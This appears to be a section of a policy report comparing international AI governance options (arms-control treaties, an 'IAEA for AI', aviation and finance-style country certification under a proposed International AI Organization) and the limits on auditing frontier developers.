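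A ban without inspectors is most useful for model outputs, which an outsider can rarely observe. Such a ban can make a purpose illegal everywhere and require governments to prosecute people who pursue it. A country that uses a model to design a biological weapon already violates the Biological Weapons Convention, just as it would with any other laboratory tool. Since 2004, a Security Council resolution has also required every country to outlaw attempts by private groups to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Neither rule requires a developer to test its model before releasing it.

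### Tanks in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe aimed to prevent a surprise invasion by capping the heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

Negotiators defined these weapons by features that inspectors could check. A battle tank, for example, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and have a gun of at least 75 mm that could turn in a full circle. Members exchanged data every year, inspected each other's bases, and destroyed more than 50,000 weapons.

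The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe failed because it set limits for two opposing alliances, and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved less than eight months after the signing. Many of the pact's members later joined NATO. A 1999 revision replaced the alliance limits with national ones, but NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

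An AI agreement could define large data centres in the same way, by their power supply and cooling equipment. Inspectors would not have to decide what a site was for, just as they never had to decide whether a tank was meant for attack or defence. But a cap that fixed each country's share of compute would soon have the same problem as the tank limits, because countries' positions in AI can change within a few years.

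Limits that apply only in one region are easy to evade. Before signing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. AI developers can rent chips in another country without moving anything, so a cap on their compute would have to count what they use abroad.

### A risk test for exports

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons from warships to rifles. A government must refuse an export if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess the risk that the buyer will use the weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, or for terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider whether safeguards could reduce that risk, and refuse the export if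 an "overriding" risk remains.

No international inspector reviews these decisions, and a government that wants a sale can judge the risk leniently. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that British ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the laws of war in Yemen. The judges applied Britain's export criteria, which contain a similar test. Ministers repeated the assessment, decided that any violations had been isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020.

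A risk test suits access to hosted models and the sale of closed weights to a known customer. Officials would judge what a particular buyer is likely to do, which is often easier than judging what anyone could do with the model. The test could be stronger for hosted models than for rifles, because a developer that discovers abuse can close the account. It doesn't work for open weights, because the developer doesn't know who will download them.

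The treaty's membership is another weakness. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying and announced in 2019 that it would not become a member. The United States could still write a similar test into its own export law. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 gave no criteria. With even a loosely worded test, the company would have known what it had to show.

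### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body similar to the IAEA. According to Hatz, critics object that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also argue that AI develops faster than international institutions can respond, that private companies do much of the work, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

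These objections matter more for some tasks than for others. An agency that tried to track every copy of every model would fail, but a register of large data centres is more feasible because they are physical objects that can be counted. Slowness is a problem for an agency that must approve each new model, but less so for one that publishes safety standards or shares test methods. The lack of agreement about the danger is the most serious objection, because an agency of any design would need governments willing to admit inspectors.

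Baker is more optimistic, arguing that preparation could reduce the problems of verifying rules on AI chips to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. This depends partly on inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price.

An AI body could reuse some features of the existing agencies without copying their inspections. Wasil and colleagues point to the way these agencies share power. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW's council reserves some of its seats for countries with large chemical industries. An AI body could guarantee seats to the United States and China. The OPCW's council makes most decisions by a two-thirds majority, so one member cannot block them, whereas Russia can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement by itself. However, the leading AI powers might refuse to join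 a body that could outvote them.

Both agencies also help members use the technology peacefully, which gives poorer countries a reason to join. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body could share safe applications in the same way. The body might also need such work to recruit good researchers, who may not want to spend their careers only policing others.

Hatz mainly concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where nobody can copy a nuclear institution. The 43 studies in the review use the comparison in three other ways. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan's apparent attempt to preserve one country's lead. The history of radical nuclear proposals also makes it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI, including international control of computing power.

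This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly object to copying the agency, not to studying the history. The review's selection also favours the comparison, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field. The review can therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not that it led them to better policies than studying aviation or finance would have.

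### Limits on how armed forces use AI

Governments can also restrict what armed forces do with AI, whoever owns the models. Lamberth and Scharre judge a weapons limit's chance of success by its desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if governments see the weapon as more horrible than useful. Its feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how many countries must take part.

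Countries' willingness to give up a weapon often depends more on how useful it is than on how horrific it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but most countries have given up gas while the nuclear powers keep their bombs. Whether countries keep an agreement depends more on fear of retaliation than on whether the agreement is legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre find that countries have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises, and that one side's violation almost always leads to violations by the other.

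Rules written too narrowly can fail as technology changes. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban did not cover. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoids this problem by banning lasers based on their purpose rather than their technical design.

A rule about a weapon's purpose is harder to check when that purpose depends on software. An armed drone that needs a human to approve each target may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change the software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating something visible instead. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. That rule would be clear and fairly easy to check, but armies would have to give up a weapon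 they find useful. Governments could also agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, since other navies can observe that behavior.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, do badly on most of these tests. They are useful to armed forces, many countries can build them, and inspectors would struggle to confirm how much control a human has. UN members have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers.

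Support for new rules on autonomous weapons is broad. 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A week earlier, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a draft protocol and finishing by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, although Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes some of them only as open to negotiating one.

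But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and their conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Israel also opposed stronger terms, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Members asked a group of government experts to draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

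The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Thöni has a point, since the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But if Lamberth and Scharre are right about legal form, it matters less whether the text is binding than whether the United States and Russia expect each other to follow it.

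Supporters of an AI treaty could also negotiate it without the countries that oppose it, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but it greatly reduced the use of mines elsewhere. Members may still leave such a treaty if they feel threatened by a country outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the mine ban because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

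## Do civil aviation and finance offer better models than arms control?

Airlines and banks follow common international rules, although no world authority can ground an aircraft or close a bank. Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear treaties as a model for AI and prefer rules of this kind. In AI Frontiers, they point to bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union.

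These bodies have little power of their own. Governments follow their standards largely because other governments can restrict access to valuable markets.

### Compliance without arms inspectors

ICAO, a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards, and each member state licenses its own airlines and pilots. ICAO then audits the states, checking whether their aviation laws are adequate and whether their officials carry them out, and publishes the results.

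National authorities impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries itself and can bar their airlines from the United States. China accepts a foreign crew licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

A penalty can also be partial. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Countries that lack expertise can get help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

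Finance has a similar system. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its reviewers check a country's laws and judge how well they work, using 11 defined outcomes. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list and the worst cases on a "black" list. Foreign banks often respond by checking payments from a listed country more closely or refusing some customers, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive.

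The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included trade penalties for countries that did not join. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators. They also had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. The trade rule was only one reason. Companies had also developed substitutes, and richer members paid many of the developing countries' costs.

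Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments accept such penalties only when they already want a treaty to succeed.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need adequate rules for civilian AI and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

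Members could make enforcing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually hurts the countries that do it, so each would rather leave it to others. Under this condition, a country that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate. But if a large market left the arrangement, others could drop the restrictions too.

National regulators would supervise the companies, so IAIO staff would not need to see a developer's code. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, its government might want a lower compute threshold but not want to explain why. It could recommend one anyway, but other members would have less reason to accept it.

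The proposal sketches three kinds of licence that each country would issue:

| Who needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, for each frontier model | More than 10^24 operations | Describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and have the risks evaluated |
| AI companies | An amount of training compute still to be set | Prove that their systems are secure, and follow guidance on sharing models |
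| Data centres | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Account for every chip, refuse unlicensed customers, and report frontier training |

The first and third thresholds are fairly consistent. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100-class chip, 1,000 chips would complete 10^24 operations in about 29 days. But 10^24 is now far below the frontier, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Trager and colleagues expected that regulators would have to adjust the 10^24 threshold.

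### How an imaginary country loses its certificate

Suppose a country called Arvenia has one successful AI company, which sells a customer-service model abroad, and one data centre with 5,000 imported chips. Its parliament passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator.

The IAIO's auditors find the law adequate. But the regulator employs only three engineers, and none has ever checked the data centre's customer records. The auditors discover that an unlicensed start-up rented 2,000 chips for a month and trained a model with about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the threshold.

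The IAIO gives Arvenia six months to correct this and offers to send its own staff to help. The government refuses, because the start-up is popular and ministers hope it will become a national champion. The IAIO withdraws the certificate.

Chip-exporting countries then stop new sales to Arvenia. The data centre can keep using its 5,000 chips, so this penalty takes effect slowly, as they become outdated. The loss of foreign markets takes effect much sooner, and it also hurts the customer-service company, which obeyed the law. That company has a strong reason to press the government for better supervision. If the government agrees, the regulator hires more engineers and penalises the start-up, the auditors return, and trade resumes.

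Arvenia's customers abroad might also challenge the ban. Trager and colleagues think such bans would probably be lawful under World Trade Organization rules, which allow restrictions needed to protect life or essential security interests. But the ban would have to contribute to safety, with no milder alternative reasonably available. Banning a harmless customer-service model because of another company's training run would be harder to defend than banning the start-up's model.

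Enforcement would be difficult for goods that were only designed with AI. A car part designed with an Arvenian model looks like any other part. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. A ban on selling access to Arvenian models would be more practical, since the seller has customers and receives payments.

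Open weights are a bigger gap. If the start-up published its model for free, it would have no foreign sales to lose, and people in certified countries could download the model whatever their governments thought of Arvenia.

Customers could also hide a large training run by dividing it among several data centres, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Ansari cites an analysis that found the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model, could in theory be disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 operations. Regulators could detect this only by combining reports from different data centres, and perhaps from different countries.

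### Who would pay, and who might be left out

AI companies would pay for evaluations and better security, and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Governments would pay for regulators. In the countries imposing penalties, chipmakers would sell less and businesses would have fewer AI products to choose from.

Small countries would find regulation relatively expensive. A team of 30 specialists at an assumed $200,000 each costs $6 million a year, whether it supervises one developer or ten. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that the IAIO could monitor companies for any government that asked, while the government kept the power to punish them. One shared team would cost less than many national ones, but someone would still have to fund it. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent, since its richer members pay for a fund that supports developing countries.

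Money would not settle who writes the rules. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues, cited by Hatz, warn that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between countries with AI and those without. People make the same criticism of the nuclear system. Ansari reports that some countries already worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. Countries with few chips get little influence from control over them, and those in what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the "Compute Desert" get almost none.

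The certification proposal would answer part of the objection by giving countries without frontier developers seats on the IAIO's board and having the IAIO or a separate body share safe AI technology with them. A country with no large data centres also has very little to regulate, so the IAIO could certify it quickly and cheaply. Otherwise, such a country might lose access to useful AI products because it could not afford the supervision required for certification.

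### What would the auditors measure?

Aviation has an obvious measure of failure: accidents. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft explain much of this, so the improvement is not all due to ICAO, but nobody disputes that flying became safer.

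FATF's record is harder to interpret. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Criminals hide money laundering, so it is much less clear how far laundering itself declined. An AI regime could likewise report rising compliance for years without anyone knowing whether the models had become safer.

AI is closer to finance than to aviation in this respect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The IAIO proposal depends on governments first agreeing on minimum standards, which is difficult because capability tests are weak.

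One response is to audit how companies develop their models, which requires less certainty about what each model can do. Just Security published a proposal of this kind in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for the United States and China. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

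The second argument is plausible for many procedures. Suppose a rule requires a company to complete tests before most of its staff can use a new model. An auditor can compare the date of the tests with the date the staff got access, without deciding how dangerous the model is. METR's review of Anthropic in 2026 showed that auditors can obtain such dates if a company cooperates. National regulators could rely on these audits, and a body such as the IAIO could check that the regulators acted on the findings.

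The first argument is less certain, since a government that is well ahead may prefer to keep racing unless it thinks the risk of disaster is high. Audits can assure each side that the other is keeping its promises, but they can't make a government willing to promise anything.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies they examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Aviation has had this problem. The FAA had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Foreign regulators could overrule the world's most influential aviation authority, but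 they did so only after the crashes. With AI, people might already have copied a model by the time it became clear that a regulator had made a mistake.

### States that want the dangerous capability

Airlines, passengers and governments all want aircraft to land safely. AI developers and governments similarly want to prevent many accidents, such as a medical model recommending the wrong dose. But a government may want a model that can break into foreign computer networks.

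Civil aviation rules were not designed to settle this kind of conflict, since the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, does not apply to military aircraft. The IAIO proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Existing AI laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the clearest example as the EU AI Act, which excludes systems meant only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments often keep their rules for such systems secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

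Arvenia could therefore regain its certificate while its army trained a hacking model in a secret data centre. Civilian rules would still be useful, because private companies do most frontier development and their models can have military uses. A regulator could require a company to test and secure such a model before anyone used it. But the rules would not stop the government from obtaining a copy and using it for attacks.

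Losing market access may also fail to deter a government that already accepts isolation. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, and North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons.

The opposite problem arises with countries that are too important to exclude. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either of its lists at that time. If the IAIO withdrew certification from the United States, members would have to give up many of the best models and risk their supply of Nvidia chips. China has a large market and is building its own chip industry, so exclusion would also hurt it less than it would hurt Arvenia.

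Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggest that a smaller group of aligned countries could start with its own standards and admit other countries later. Such a group could act sooner and share information more freely, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. If China stayed out, the group would have no authority over the developers of the best open-weight models.
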